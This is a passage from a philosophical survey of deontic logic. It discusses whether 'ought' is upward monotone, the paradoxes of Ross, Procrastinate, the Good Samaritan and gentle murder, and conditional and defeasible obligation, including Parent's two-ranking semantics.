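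2. Necessarily, if he accepts and writes it, he accepts.
3. So Procrastinate ought to accept.

Jackson and Pargetter agree with line 1, because accepting and writing is the best thing Procrastinate can do. They reject line 3, because accepting would lead to the worst outcome. This case goes further than Ross's, because people think Procrastinate ought to decline. They find "You ought to post the letter or burn it" misleading, but they don't think you ought to avoid both.

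Eliot Watkins gives a case with a quantifier in *How to be reasonable about the meaning of 'ought'* (2026). As Schlenker describes it in *Defusing Watkins' Paradox for the semantics of deontic modals*, a machine has 100 buttons and costs 1 euro to play. One button wins 10 euros, but the player doesn't know which.

1. I ought to press the right button.
2. Necessarily, if I press the right button, I press a button.
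3. So I ought to press a button.

Pressing the right button leaves the player 9 euros better off. A random press costs 1 euro and has one chance in 100 of winning 10 euros, so it loses 0.90 euros on average. It therefore seems that the player ought not to press a button.

In symbols, the argument replaces the restrictor of "some" with a more general one:

- O∃x(Right(x) ∧ Press(x))
- □∀x(Right(x) → Button(x))
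- O∃x(Button(x) ∧ Press(x))

Moving the quantifier doesn't block the inference. Suppose the right button is number 37, and line 1 means that 37 is a button the player ought to press. Then the player presses 37 in every ideal world, and so presses a button in every ideal world.

Watkins had already challenged the standard account of "ought" on related grounds in his doctoral thesis, *Within ‘Reason’* (2023). He argues that the account is incompatible with the connection between what people ought to do and what they have reason to do, and he proposes to define "ought" by how much reason there is for doing something. The game illustrates his objection, since the player has an excellent reason to press the right button but apparently a poor one to press a button.

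### Does "or" offer a choice?

Ross's conclusion sounds wrong because it suggests that you may burn the letter. Linguists call this suggestion a free choice inference. Von Fintel points out that rejecting inheritance doesn't explain where the suggestion comes from, so critics of inheritance need a theory of free choice as much as its defenders do.

He treats the suggestion as an implicature, which listeners infer from the speaker's choice of words but which isn't part of the sentence's meaning. If posting were the only acceptable action, the speaker could have said "You ought to post the letter". Since the speaker chose a longer and weaker sentence, listeners infer that either action is acceptable. On this view, Ross's conclusion is true but misleading.

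Aloni, who used conceptual covers to deal with the two swimmers, builds free choice into the meaning instead. On her account, "You ought to post it or burn it" requires each of the two actions to occur in at least one of the best worlds. The sentence is false because you don't burn the letter in any of them.

Two observations favour the view that free choice is an implicature rather than part of the meaning. First, "You don't have to wear a tie or a scarf" means that neither is required. If free choice were part of the meaning, the sentence could also be true because a tie is compulsory, leaving you no choice, but it is very hard to hear it that way. Second, von Fintel notes that someone who says that John ought to wear a tie or a scarf can add that John is free to choose between them without sounding repetitive.

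Cariani (2013), in *‘Ought’ and Resolution Semantics*, replies that people can reject Ross's conclusion outright, although they can't normally reject a sentence because of what it implicates. For example, "Everyone is Italian or French" suggests that not everyone is Italian, but one can't coherently doubt the sentence on the grounds that everyone is Italian. By contrast, Cariani finds it intelligible to doubt that Lynn ought to wear a tie or a scarf and then add that she ought to wear a scarf.

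Von Fintel answers that "ought" resists interpretation under negative expressions such as "doubt", so the example is unreliable. The effect disappears with "have to", which easily takes scope under negation. It is incoherent to say that Lynn doesn't have to wear a tie or a scarf but does have to wear a scarf. His argument seems stronger, although both sides rely mostly on their own reactions to rather strained sentences.

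Cariani makes another point in his later survey that is harder to dismiss. He says that Ross's step sounds much less bad when "must" expresses a conclusion from evidence. For example, "She must have posted the letter, so she must have posted it or burnt it" is pointless but not alarming. Free choice arises with both evidential and deontic uses of modal verbs, so anyone who explains the problem by free choice alone would have to explain why the two cases differ.

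Melissa Fusco attributes the problem to the word "or". In her semantics, as Cariani presents it, a disjunction inside "ought" keeps only the parts that are true in the actual world. If you burn the letter, "You ought to post it or burn it" amounts to "You ought to burn it", which is false. If you post it, the sentence amounts to "You ought to post it", which is true. This explains why someone who burns the letter can't use the sentence as an excuse. But it doesn't explain Procrastinate's case, which doesn't involve "or".

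### Speakers will not split premise from conclusion

If inheritance fails, a speaker should be able to assert the premise and deny the conclusion. But "Procrastinate has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept" sounds like a contradiction. Blumberg and Hawthorne, in *Inheritance*, find that it sounds just as bad with the halves reversed. Von Fintel gives an example that doesn't involve weakness of will, in which a host tells a guest that she doesn't have to bring alcohol but does have to bring wine. The corresponding sentence about the game, "I have to press the right button, but I don't have to press a button", also sounds contradictory.

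This evidence counts against two otherwise natural accounts of "ought":

- Actualism: OA is true when the closest world where A holds is better than the closest world where it doesn't.
- Expected value: OA is true when A has a higher expected value than its negation.

Actualism and the expected-value account both fit the original judgements about Procrastinate. If he accepted, he wouldn't write the review, or very probably wouldn't, so accepting is worse than declining. But accepting *and* writing is better than failing to do both. The expected-value account also fits the judgements about Watkins's game. Pressing the right button is worth 9 euros, more than not pressing it, while pressing a button is worth −0.90 euros, less than leaving the machine alone. Actualism fits the game less well, because it makes the verdict depend on which button the player would press. If she would press number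 37, the right button, then actualism implies that she ought to press a button, although nothing she knows favours doing so.

Both accounts make "has to accept and write" true and "has to accept" false at the same time, so it should be fine to assert the first and deny the second, but doing so sounds bad. An actualist could reply that Procrastinate might write the review after all, in which case he ought to accept. Blumberg and Hawthorne point out that the combination sounds equally bad when we know that he won't write. Cariani concedes that critics of inheritance, himself included, have done little to explain these judgements systematically.

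A further argument for inheritance uses the word "any", which usually needs a downward monotone position. "You don't have to bring any alcohol" is good English. If "have to" is upward monotone, as inheritance requires, negating it creates such a position. Without inheritance, "any" needs another explanation here. Cariani replies that "any" also appears in "It's fifty percent likely that Mary didn't eat any of the cookies", where its position isn't downward monotone in the sentence as a whole because of "fifty percent likely". "Any" may need only some smaller part of the sentence to be downward monotone, so this argument is weaker than the one from contradictory-sounding sentences.

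### Cariani's options and benchmark

Someone who rejects inheritance still has to explain why most general duties hold. You ought to feed your pets, even though feeding them poison is forbidden. If you never had a duty to do something that could be done in an impermissible way, you would have hardly any duties. Inheritance explains the general duty easily, because a duty to give the pets safe food implies a duty to give them food.

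Cariani tries to preserve such duties without inheritance. His resolution semantics ranks options, which are mutually exclusive courses of action described in as much detail as the conversation requires. A benchmark divides the permissible options from the impermissible ones. "You ought to do A" is true when three conditions hold:

- Every option settles whether you do A.
- You do A in every top-ranked option.
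- Every option in which you do A is permissible.

Procrastinate's options look like this:

| Option | Rank | Permissible? |
|---|---|---|
| accept and write | top | yes |
| decline | middle | yes |
| accept without writing | bottom | no |

"He ought to accept and write" meets all three conditions. "He ought to accept" fails the last one, because accepting without writing is an impermissible way of accepting. Ross's conclusion fails for the same reason, since mentioning the fire makes burning the letter a relevant option. In Watkins's game, pressing a wrong button is a way of pressing a button, so if pressing a wrong one falls below the benchmark, "I ought to press a button" is false too.

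"You ought to feed your pets" is true because poisoning them isn't normally an option under discussion. Strangely, the sentence becomes false if someone mentions poison, so that giving poisoned food becomes a separate option.

Blumberg and Hawthorne find a worse problem with prohibitions. Suppose a restaurant offers beef, tofu, chicken and prawns, and the chicken and prawns are poisoned. You clearly ought not to order the chicken, and you clearly ought not to order the prawns. But ordering the prawns is an impermissible way of not ordering the chicken, so Cariani's last condition makes "You ought not to order the chicken" false. It also makes "You ought not to order the prawns" false, because ordering the chicken is an impermissible way of not ordering the prawns.

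Resolution semantics also loses part of the duality between obligation and permission. If you must post the letter, you aren't permitted to do anything that involves neither posting nor burning it. By duality, you ought to post it or burn it, which Cariani denies. He can hardly keep full duality, because it would bring inheritance back if we also accept that B is permissible whenever A is permissible and implies B. Suppose A implies B and OA holds. If not-B were permissible, then not-A would be too, because not-B implies not-A. But OA rules that out, so not-B is impermissible and, by duality, OB holds.

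The system does have a well-understood logic. Cariani reports that Frederik Van De Putte completed it by splitting the obligation operator into three operators that each behave like an ordinary necessity operator. So orderly inference is still possible without inheritance for "ought", though the rules are more complicated.

### What Procrastinate can decide today

Von Fintel thinks the judgements about Procrastinate involve a change of context. When we say he ought not to accept, we hold his procrastination fixed and ignore worlds where he writes the review. Mentioning "accept and write" makes those worlds relevant again, and then he ought to accept. Von Fintel cites an older case from Hans Kamp (1973). A man under the window of a burning house ought to tell the girl inside to jump, and catch her. But if he can't catch her, or won't risk it, he certainly ought not to tell her to jump.

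Blumberg and Hawthorne agree that the context changes but deny that we ignore the worlds where Procrastinate writes. In their revised case, he is generally reliable and would quite probably finish the review, but if he accepts and then fails, the resulting crisis will close several universities and thousands of academics will lose their jobs. "He ought to accept" still sounds false to them, and improbability can't be our reason for ignoring the worlds where he writes.

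Aaron Bronfman and Janice Dowell suggest that the ranking of worlds changes instead, from one based on outcomes to one based on how well we can expect Procrastinate to do his job after accepting or declining. Blumberg and Hawthorne object that "He ought to do something other than accept and write" would then have a true reading, and they can't hear such a reading.

On Blumberg and Hawthorne's own account, the set of alternatives changes. "He ought to do A" is true when every top-ranked alternative implies that he does A. It also presupposes that every alternative settles whether he does A, and without this the sentence is neither true nor false. There are two relevant sets:

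- Coarse: accept; decline.
- Fine: accept and write; accept without writing; decline.

By default, listeners choose alternatives that the agent can immediately decide between. Procrastinate can accept or decline today, so listeners evaluate "He ought to accept" with the coarse set. Declining has the higher expected value, so the sentence is false. "He ought to accept and write" has no truth value with the coarse set, because accepting leaves open whether he writes, so listeners switch to the fine set, where accepting and writing ranks highest.

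With either set of alternatives, the duty to accept and write implies the duty to accept whenever "accept and write" and "accept" both have truth values. If the alternatives rarely change in mid-sentence, this explains why nobody will assert the first duty and deny the second together. It also explains why "He ought to accept and write, so he ought to accept" sounds acceptable. Accounts that make the conclusion simply false can't easily explain that.

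To test the role of immediate control, Blumberg and Hawthorne compare two game shows. In both, a red button guarantees Alex $1,000, whichever other button he pushes. Blue with black pays $1,100, and blue with white pays nothing. Alex doesn't know any of this. If he has to push the buttons a minute apart, "Alex ought to push the blue button first" sounds wrong. If he pushes one button with each hand at once, "Alex ought to push the blue button with his left hand" sounds true to them, because pushing blue and black is now a single choice. They report a similar contrast with two treaties, where signing only one would lead to war, and say that their informants agreed, though this is limited evidence for a claim about English.

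A reviewer objected that the coarse set would create silly duties. Suppose that eating leftovers now is worth 10 and eating them tomorrow is worth 12, but if you wait there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of forgetting them and letting them rot. Blumberg and Hawthorne calculate that the account implies you ought to eat them now only if the spoiled leftovers would be worth less than −1,988, because 0.999 × 12 + 0.001 × (−1,988) = 10. Ordinary leftovers aren't that bad, but if they would release a gas that ruined everything else in the fridge, eating them now might well be the right advice.

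### Which button?

Schlenker defends inheritance by finding a hidden quantifier in "I ought to press a button". The sentence has two readings on his view:

- There is at least one way of pressing a button that I ought to take.
- For every relevant way of pressing a button, I ought to take it.

If the ways of pressing a button correspond to the individual buttons, the "at least one" reading is roughly ∃x(Button(x) ∧ O Press(x)), and the "every" reading is roughly ∀x(Button(x) → O Press(x)). The "at least one" reading follows from "I ought to press the right button", and Schlenker accepts that it is true. The "every" reading doesn't follow, because the restrictor of "every" is downward monotone. It allows inferences to more specific terms, but "button" is more general than "right button". The "every" reading is also false, since 99 of the buttons lose money. Schlenker argues that people deciding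 what to do naturally choose the "every" reading, because they could know that the "at least one" reading is true without knowing which button to press.

The proposal lets "ought" remain upward monotone, but the "every" reading is too demanding. Suppose all 100 buttons win the prize and the player may press only one. She ought to press a button, but there is no particular button she ought to press, let alone all 100. Both formulas are false, while O∃x(Button(x) ∧ Press(x)) is true. The case of the lifeguard and the two swimmers follows the same pattern.

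Blumberg and Hawthorne's account extends more easily to the game. The player's immediate alternatives are to press button 1, button 2, and so on up to 100, or to walk away. Given her information, each press has an expected value of −0.90, so walking away ranks highest and "I ought to press a button" is false. These alternatives don't settle whether she presses the right button, because for all she knows, button 37 might or might not be the right one. So "I ought to press the right button" makes listeners switch to different alternatives: press the right button, press a wrong one, or walk away. Pressing the right button then ranks highest, so both this sentence and "I ought to press a button" are true.

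The verdict still depends on whose information determines the ranking. An engineer who knows that the answer is 37 would rank that button highest and could say with some justification, "She ought to press a button, namely 37." Blumberg and Hawthorne allow the ranking to use information that the agent lacks, as they must if Alex ought to push the blue button. So both may be right when the player says that she ought not to press a button and the engineer says that she ought to, and inheritance holds for each of them.

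### A shaft, but not just any shaft

The engineer's use of "ought" is often called objective because it depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knows them. A subjective "ought" depends on the agent's information. One might expect an agent who knows that she objectively ought to do something to conclude that she subjectively ought to do it too.

Daniel Muñoz and Jack Spencer use a version of a well-known case to deny this. In the usual version, ten miners are trapped in shaft A or shaft B, and the rescuers don't know which. Floodwater is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. If they block the right one, everyone survives, and if they block the wrong one, all ten die. The sensible choice is to block neither, in which case one miner dies.

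But the rescuers know that either they objectively ought to block A or they objectively ought to block B. Either way, they objectively ought to block a shaft. So they can know this even though blocking one would be reckless. Muñoz and Spencer accept this result and conclude that knowing that one objectively ought to do something doesn't always settle what one subjectively ought to do.

Richard Chappell, in *Monotonicity and Inadvisable Oughts* (2020), thinks the case refutes inheritance instead. On his view, whether the rescuers objectively ought to block a shaft depends on which one they would block. If they would choose the wrong one, blocking a shaft would kill everyone, so it isn't something they ought to do. Someone who blocks the wrong shaft has blocked a shaft, but she can hardly claim to have done something she had decisive reason to do.

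A commenter on the article objects to this with a case from Jackson. Raising both hands would be best, raising neither would be acceptable, and raising only the left would be disastrous. An evil person plans to raise only the left. The commenter finds it obvious that this person ought to raise his left hand, as part of raising both, and says that even Jackson now agrees. Blumberg and Hawthorne's account would support this judgement, since raising both hands is a single immediate choice, but Chappell doesn't share it.

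Muñoz and Chappell also disagree about what an omniscient adviser would say. Muñoz says that if the miners are in A, the adviser would tell the rescuers to block A, and would thereby advise them to block a shaft. Chappell asks how the adviser should answer the yes-or-no question "Should we block a shaft?" Muñoz and Spencer agree that "yes" would be the wrong answer if the rescuers would get no further help. Chappell takes this to show that their objective "ought" is no longer connected to advice.

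Spencer and Chappell end up close to agreement. Spencer grants that we can define an "ought" that depends on what would actually happen, and suggests that ethicists should perhaps care about it. He doubts only that the English word ever has this meaning. Chappell grants that "have to" is upward monotone, but thinks "ought" can also mean something like "advisable". It may be inadvisable to block a shaft even when it is advisable to block shaft A. He suspects the dispute is largely terminological. That seems right about the miners, since everyone agrees on what to tell the rescuers.

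### What we lose without inheritance

For anyone writing or applying rules, this dispute is about more than the meaning of "ought", most simply because inheritance lets us break duties into parts. If the robot ought to collect Ada and take her to the X-ray department, then it ought to collect her. On the expected-value account, the robot has no duty to collect her if it is likely to break down on the way and leave her stranded. That may be good advice about an unreliable robot, but it makes every part of an instruction depend on a forecast about the rest.

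Rules also become harder to combine. In SDL, the wide-scope rules that every patient ought to be escorted and that only patients ought to be in ward 3 imply that everyone in ward 3 ought to be escorted. Resolution semantics can make both rules true and the conclusion false. Let Ada be the only patient, let Ben be a painter, and let the hospital have two relevant options:

| Option | In ward 3 | Escorted | Permissible? |
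|---|---|---|---|
| top-ranked | Ada | Ada | yes |
| bottom-ranked | Ben | Ben | no |

Both original rules are true because only the top-ranked option complies with them. The conclusion that everyone in ward 3 ought to be escorted is false, because the impermissible bottom-ranked option, where the robot looks after Ben and neglects Ada, also complies with it. An ideal inclusion is therefore no longer enough to justify replacing one predicate with another inside an obligation.

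Rejecting inheritance also puts inferences about what isn't required at risk. If visitors don't have to sign anything, a receptionist will infer that they don't have to sign the fire register. This inference relies on inheritance, by which a duty to sign the register would imply a duty to sign something. Inferring a specific prohibition from a general one relies on inheritance too. Under resolution semantics, a general ban on smoking needn't cover cigars if smoking a cigarette is another relevant and impermissible option, just as the poisoned prawns undermined the ban on the chicken.

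Blumberg and Hawthorne keep all these inferences as long as the alternatives stay the same and settle everything that the premises and conclusion mention, so anyone drawing the inferences has to check both conditions. They acknowledge that this kind of validity isn't transitive. A may support B, and B may support C, without A supporting C, because B can have a presupposition that A and C lack. They don't think this undermines their own use of this notion of validity, which is mostly limited to single steps. It matters more in a long derivation, where the conclusion may not follow from the initial rules even if each step is valid by itself.

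## Duties triggered by facts: the Good Samaritan and rules with exceptions

Inheritance makes rules easy to combine, but it also seems to turn a duty to help injured people into a duty that there be injured people. Arthur Prior raised this problem, now known as the Good Samaritan paradox, in 1958. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Jones ought to help Smith, a robbery victim. If this means "It ought to be that Smith is a robbery victim and Jones helps him", then by inheritance it ought to be that Smith is a robbery victim.

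A version with a quantifier goes as follows:

1. It ought to be that someone is injured and treated.
2. Whoever is injured and treated is injured.
3. So it ought to be that someone is injured.

In SDL, O∃x(Injured(x) ∧ Treated(x)) entails O∃x Injured(x), just as "you ought to post the letter" entails "you ought to post it or burn it" in Ross's example. Everyone accepts Ross's premise, but a defender of SDL can reject the premise about the injured. It is a poor translation of the duty to treat them, and it is false if the ideal worlds contain no injuries.

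### Moving the injury outside the obligation

The obvious repair is to give O narrow scope: ∃x(Injured(x) ∧ O Treated(x)), which means that someone is in fact injured and that person ought to be treated. Suppose Ben was injured when he slipped on the wet floor, and let "treated" mean only that a doctor sees the person, as at a check-up.

| Predicate | Actual world | Ideal world |
|---|---|---|
| injured | Ben | nobody |
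| treated | nobody | Ben |

The narrow-scope obligation is true and "It ought to be that someone is injured" is false, so the unwelcome step is invalid.

The repair works only if "treated" has that broad meaning. If it means "treated for an injury", then Treated(x) implies Injured(x). Narrow scope keeps only the restrictor outside O, and "treated" is still inside it, so we can still infer "Ben ought to be injured" from "Ben ought to be treated" by inheritance.

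With the generous meaning, the model correctly implies that Ben ought to see a doctor, but it does so because he sees one in a world where nothing is wrong with him. His injury therefore plays no part in creating the duty. We could instead let the ideal worlds share our past, as Jeffery proposes. The doctor then treats Ben in those worlds because he is hurt, but "It ought to be that someone is injured" becomes true again.

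The repair also works only when the duty concerns a particular injured person. Suppose Ada and Ben are both injured, and the only doctor may see either of them but not both. In the two ideal worlds nobody is injured, and the doctor sees Ada in one and Ben in the other. "One of the injured people ought to be treated" seems right, but it is false on both the narrow and the wide reading, as in the example of the two patients and the hospital bed.

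With the actual-world restrictor, O∃x(@Injured(x) ∧ Treated(x)) is again true. Inheritance still applies, but it yields only O∃x @Injured(x), which says that each ideal world contains someone who is injured in the actual world. This is harmless, because Ada and Ben both exist in the ideal worlds and are in perfect health there.

### Gentle murder

James Forrester's paradox of 1984 puts more pressure on the scope repair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out with a man called Doe:

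1. Doe ought not to kill his mother: O¬k.
2. If Doe kills her, he ought to kill her gently: k → Og.
3. Doe kills her: k.
4. So he ought to kill her gently: Og, from lines 2 and 3.
5. Killing her gently implies killing her, so he ought to kill her: Ok, by inheritance.
6. So it is not the case that he ought not to kill her: ¬O¬k, by axiom D.

Line 6 contradicts line 1. The "if" clause is already outside O, so we can't remove the contradiction by moving a restrictor out of O. The contradiction comes from the duty itself, because one can't kill gently without killing.

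The formula ∃e(Killing(e) ∧ O Gentle(e)) takes "kill" out of the duty by quantifying over events. It means that there is a killing and it ought to be gentle. The formula is false if a predicate is true only of things that exist in the world in question, as Hilpinen and McNamara stipulate, because the ideal worlds contain no such killing and so the event isn't gentle there. To make the formula true, the same event would have to occur in the ideal worlds as something gentle and non-lethal, which seems implausible for a stabbing.

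### What speakers take for granted

In *Local Information in Discourse*, Kendrick (2024) argues that the Good Samaritan paradox is about presupposition. Someone who says "John ought to help the person who was robbed" takes the robbery for granted and asserts only that John ought to help. On this view, the paradox comes from treating the robbery as part of what ought to be.

Rejecting inheritance alone wouldn't solve the problem. "John shouldn't know that he insulted Mary" presupposes that he insulted her. On many theories, a presupposition has to hold in all the worlds that "should" ranges over, which would make "John should insult Mary" true. This result doesn't depend on inheritance, because not knowing that he insulted her doesn't imply that he did.

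The usual solution, which Kendrick traces to Heim and von Fintel, is to allow "It ought to be that A" only when A is true in some of the relevant worlds and false in others. "Someone ought to be robbed" fails this requirement if everyone is taking the robbery for granted, but so do some acceptable sentences. Kendrick's examples include "There ought to be world peace, but I know it's impossible" and "It's certain John will go to college, and he should."

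Kendrick instead lets the presupposition restrict which worlds "ought" concerns. "John ought to stop smoking" presupposes that he has smoked, so it concerns the best of the worlds where he has. "John ought to have smoked" has no such presupposition, so it concerns the best worlds overall. The first can therefore be true and the second false. Inheritance still holds whenever both sentences concern the same worlds.

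A contrast between two verbs supports this diagnosis. "Carol should realize that she offended Tom" doesn't suggest that she should have offended him, but "John should demonstrate that he feels apologetic" does imply that he should feel apologetic. Realizing something and demonstrating it both require it to be true, but on Kendrick's view only "realize" presupposes it. If inheritance caused the problem, the two verbs should behave alike.

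Earlier parts of a sentence can also restrict "ought". "John murdered someone and he ought to go to prison" means that he ought to go to prison given the murder. Similarly, "If Smith murders Jones, he ought to murder him gently" is about the best of the worlds where the murder happens. Adding that Smith does murder Jones doesn't let us conclude that he murders him gently in the best worlds overall. Forrester's argument therefore fails at line 4, before inheritance applies. Kratzer's theory also blocks that step, but it relies on a particular account of "if", which Kendrick's doesn't need.

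The theory also handles the two casualties, since "Ada and Ben are injured, and the doctor ought to treat one of them" concerns worlds where both are hurt. But, as Kendrick acknowledges, the second half of "John was mugged and someone ought to be mugged" comes out trivially true, because someone is mugged in every world under consideration. Restoring the requirement that A be open would remove this difficulty, but it would also rule out "If the Dalai Lama is mad, then he should be mad", which is a sensible thing to say about someone who never gets angry without good reason.

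### From "every" to "some"

"Every injured person ought to be treated" implies "Some injured person ought to be treated" if there are injured people, but the worlds in which they must exist depend on how we read the sentences. If the first sentence means that each person who is actually injured ought to be treated, the inference requires an injured person in the actual world. If it means that it ought to be the case that every injured person is treated, the inference requires an injured person in every ideal world, where all obligations are met.

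On the narrow reading, the duty concerns people who are actually injured. Suppose ∀x(Injured(x) → O Treated(x)) is true and Ben is injured. Then Ben ought to be treated, so ∃x(Injured(x) ∧ O Treated(x)) is true.

On the wide reading, the inference from "every" to "some" needs the extra premise that every ideal world contains an injured person, O∃x Injured(x). If O∀x(Injured(x) → Treated(x)) is also true, the injured person in each ideal world is treated there, so O∃x(Injured(x) ∧ Treated(x)) follows. But the extra premise is the conclusion that made the Good Samaritan argument objectionable. A hospital that accepts the wide-scope rule for "every" should therefore usually reject the wide-scope sentence with "some".

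With @ on the restrictor, actual injured people are again enough, provided that at least one of them exists in each ideal world, which a constant domain guarantees.

A rule with "every" is vacuously true when nobody fits its description, and so is the opposite rule. If nobody is injured in the ideal worlds, it ought to be that every injured person is treated, and also that every injured person is left on the floor. The narrow reading has the same defect when nobody is actually injured.

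Roderick Chisholm's 1963 paradox comes from a similar defect. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours, but if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if we put the whole conditional inside O, it follows merely from Jones's duty to go. He goes in every ideal world, so anything is true there "if he doesn't go". If we put the "if" clause outside O instead, the conditional follows merely from his going, when he does go. Neither formula captures a rule about what to do in a situation that may never arise.

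### Fingers and asparagus

Some facts trigger an exception to a duty. John Horty's example, which Parent (2026), in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics*, takes up, has three rules of etiquette:

- You ought not to eat with your fingers.
- You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
- If you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

Give the first and third rules narrow scope, with "no diner ought to" meaning that each diner ought not to. The restrictor "diner" is then outside O, so an actual inclusion is enough to replace it with something more specific:

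1. No diner ought to eat with their fingers: ∀x(Diner(x) → O¬Fingers(x)).
2. Everyone with asparagus is a diner: ∀x(Asparagus(x) → Diner(x)).
3. So no one with asparagus ought to eat with their fingers: ∀x(Asparagus(x) → O¬Fingers(x)).
4. Everyone with asparagus ought to eat with their fingers: ∀x(Asparagus(x) → O Fingers(x)).

Suppose the waiter brings Ada asparagus. Line 4 gives O Fingers(Ada), which by axiom D implies ¬O¬Fingers(Ada). This contradicts O¬Fingers(Ada), which follows from line 3.

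In SDL, the rules of etiquette and the fact that asparagus eaters are diners together imply that nobody eats asparagus, because the rules are consistent only if nobody does.

Wide scope gives a milder version of the same absurdity. If the rules are O∀x(Diner(x) → ¬Fingers(x)) and O∀x(Asparagus(x) → Fingers(x)), and only diners have asparagus in the ideal worlds, then anyone with asparagus in an ideal world would both eat and not eat with their fingers. So nobody has asparagus in any ideal world, which means it ought to be that nobody has asparagus.

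### Conditional obligation

A common response is to build the condition into the operator, as Parent and Pichler's system F does. In the standard preference semantics, O(B/A), read as "It ought to be that B, given A", is true when B holds in all the best worlds where A is true. A plain OB instead requires B to hold in all the best worlds overall.

Let f stand for "you eat with your fingers" and a for "you have asparagus". Suppose that in the best worlds you have no asparagus and don't eat with your fingers, but in the best worlds where you have asparagus, you do eat with your fingers. Then O¬f and O(f/a) are true, and O(¬f/a) is false. The general prohibition doesn't extend to asparagus because the best worlds with asparagus needn't be among the best worlds overall. The condition in O(B/A) is therefore not a downward position. Replacing A with a narrower condition can make a true statement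 false, even when the narrower condition necessarily implies A.

Conditional obligation can also handle the Good Samaritan case. "Given that Ben is injured, he ought to be treated" concerns the best of the worlds where he is injured, and it can be true even if nobody is injured in the best worlds overall. Similarly, "Given that Doe kills his mother, he ought to kill her gently" is compatible with a duty not to kill her. James Tomberlin used an operator of this kind for the Good Samaritan in 1981. Kendrick objects that this doesn't explain why a sentence without an "if" should have a conditional meaning.

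But now too few obligations follow. The asparagus rule has nothing to do with napkins, so someone with asparagus should still put a napkin on their lap, O(n/a). This doesn't follow from On, because napkins might be on the floor in all the best asparagus worlds. O¬f also doesn't imply O(¬f/a), even when it is the only rule, although a child who has heard only "Don't eat with your fingers" would naturally apply it to asparagus.

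O¬f and O(f/a) still have an unwanted consequence, O¬a, which means that you ought not to be served asparagus. Suppose one of the best worlds overall contains asparagus. That world is also one of the best asparagus worlds, so by O(f/a) people there use their fingers. But by O¬f they don't, so none of the best worlds contains asparagus. Parent calls this the "fallacy of the prohibited exception", because the semantics makes asparagus forbidden merely for being an exception. Horty doubted that serving asparagus should make a world non-ideal.

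One can avoid O¬a by ranking the worlds where people eat asparagus properly as high as the worlds with cutlery and no asparagus. James Delgrande's 2020 account does this, but then O¬f, the prohibition on eating with fingers, no longer follows, because people eat with their fingers in some of the best worlds. Parent calls this the drowning effect. It matters for checking compliance, because a diner can't violate a prohibition that no longer holds.

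### Parent's two rankings

To solve this, Parent ranks worlds twice, once by how normal they are and once by how good they are. Two statements fix the ranking by normality: you normally don't have asparagus, but at the restaurant you normally do. The three rules of etiquette fix the ranking by goodness.

A world is less normal the more of these statements it falsifies, with more specific statements compared first. Worlds where you are not at the restaurant and there is no asparagus are the most normal because they falsify neither statement. Worlds with asparagus come next because they falsify only the general statement. Worlds where you are at the restaurant without asparagus come last because they falsify the specific one.

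**Overriding.** One rule overrides another when three conditions hold:

- The two rules require incompatible things.
- The overriding rule has a more specific condition.
- That condition is compatible with obeying the other rule.

The asparagus rule meets all three conditions, so it creates an exception to the ban on eating with fingers. "If you kill, kill gently" doesn't override "Do not kill", because its condition, killing, violates that ban even when done gently.

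**Violations.** A world violates a rule when the rule's condition holds there and its requirement isn't met, unless the condition of an overriding rule also holds. Eating asparagus with your fingers therefore violates nothing. One world is at least as good as another when every rule it violates is also violated by the other. With napkins on laps throughout, the worlds compare as follows:

| World | Normality | Rules violated |
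|---|---|---|
| no restaurant, no asparagus, cutlery | highest | none |
| no restaurant, no asparagus, fingers | highest | ban on fingers |
| asparagus, fingers | middle | none |
| asparagus, cutlery | middle | asparagus rule |
| restaurant, no asparagus, cutlery | lowest | none |
| restaurant, no asparagus, fingers | lowest | ban on fingers |

Taking the napkin away adds a violation of the napkin rule in every row.

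To evaluate the conditional obligation O(B/A), we compare the most normal worlds where A and B are both true with the most normal worlds where A is true and B is false. O(B/A) is true when the first group contains a world v such that no world in the second group is at least as good as v.

Applying this to the dinner gives the results Horty wanted:

- O¬f is true. The most normal worlds with cutlery include one with no violations, while the most normal worlds with fingers all violate the ban.
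- O¬a is false. The most normal worlds with asparagus include one with no violations, where people use their fingers, and no world is better than that.
- O(f/a) is true and O(¬f/a) is false, because with asparagus on the plate only cutlery violates a rule about fingers.
- O(n/a) is true, because an asparagus world without violations must have napkins on laps.

O¬f, the ban on eating with the fingers, holds only because of the normality ranking. Without the ranking, the second group for O¬f would include worlds where people properly eat asparagus with their fingers. Nobody violates a duty in those worlds, so the ban would fail.

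Under this semantics, adding a rule can also remove a conclusion. If the ban on fingers is the only rule, and one can eat asparagus with cutlery, then O(¬f/a) follows, as the child assumed. Adding the asparagus rule removes that conclusion. Parent proves more generally that a rule extends to any more specific condition under which one can still obey it, as long as no other rule overrides it.

Parent's guarantee that an overridden rule won't drown requires a statement that the exceptional condition doesn't normally hold. It also requires that obeying the rule is possible and that some of the most normal worlds break it. So whoever writes the rules has to say which situations are unusual, as well as what to do in them.

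This can go wrong in the restaurant example, where the most normal restaurant worlds all contain asparagus. The definitions therefore make "Given that you are at the restaurant, you ought to eat with your fingers" true, but adding that you have no asparagus reverses the conclusion. The first conclusion is a reasonable guess about a typical dinner there but bad advice for someone who hasn't yet seen the plate.

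An alternative is to write the exceptions into the rules. Piazza and Sabatini (2025), in *A Logic for Default Deontic Reasoning*, attach to each rule a record of what must and must not follow from the facts for the rule to apply. Their example is a rule that a man who prays ought to wear tefillin, unless it is night. This approach doesn't need a ranking of worlds, but whoever writes a rule has to list its exceptions.

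The two approaches are more similar than they look. Parent shows that if we leave out the normality statements and use the best-worlds reading of obligation, we can translate his rules into a system of explicit if-then norms by adding "unless" clauses. The ban on fingers becomes "If you have no asparagus, do not eat with your fingers". From this norm alone, we can't conclude whether the ban applies to a diner whose plate we haven't seen. The normality ranking fills that gap.

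Parent's language has no quantifiers, but for a finite group of diners we can write a general rule either as a single rule covering everyone or as a separate rule for each diner. Suppose Ada and Ben are the only diners and Ada has asparagus. If the ban is a single rule, "Neither Ada nor Ben is to eat with their fingers", then the asparagus rule for Ada overrides all of it, and Ben can eat his soup with his fingers without violating any rule. If there is a separate ban for each diner, the asparagus rule overrides only Ada's.

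## How machine-ethics systems represent quantified duties

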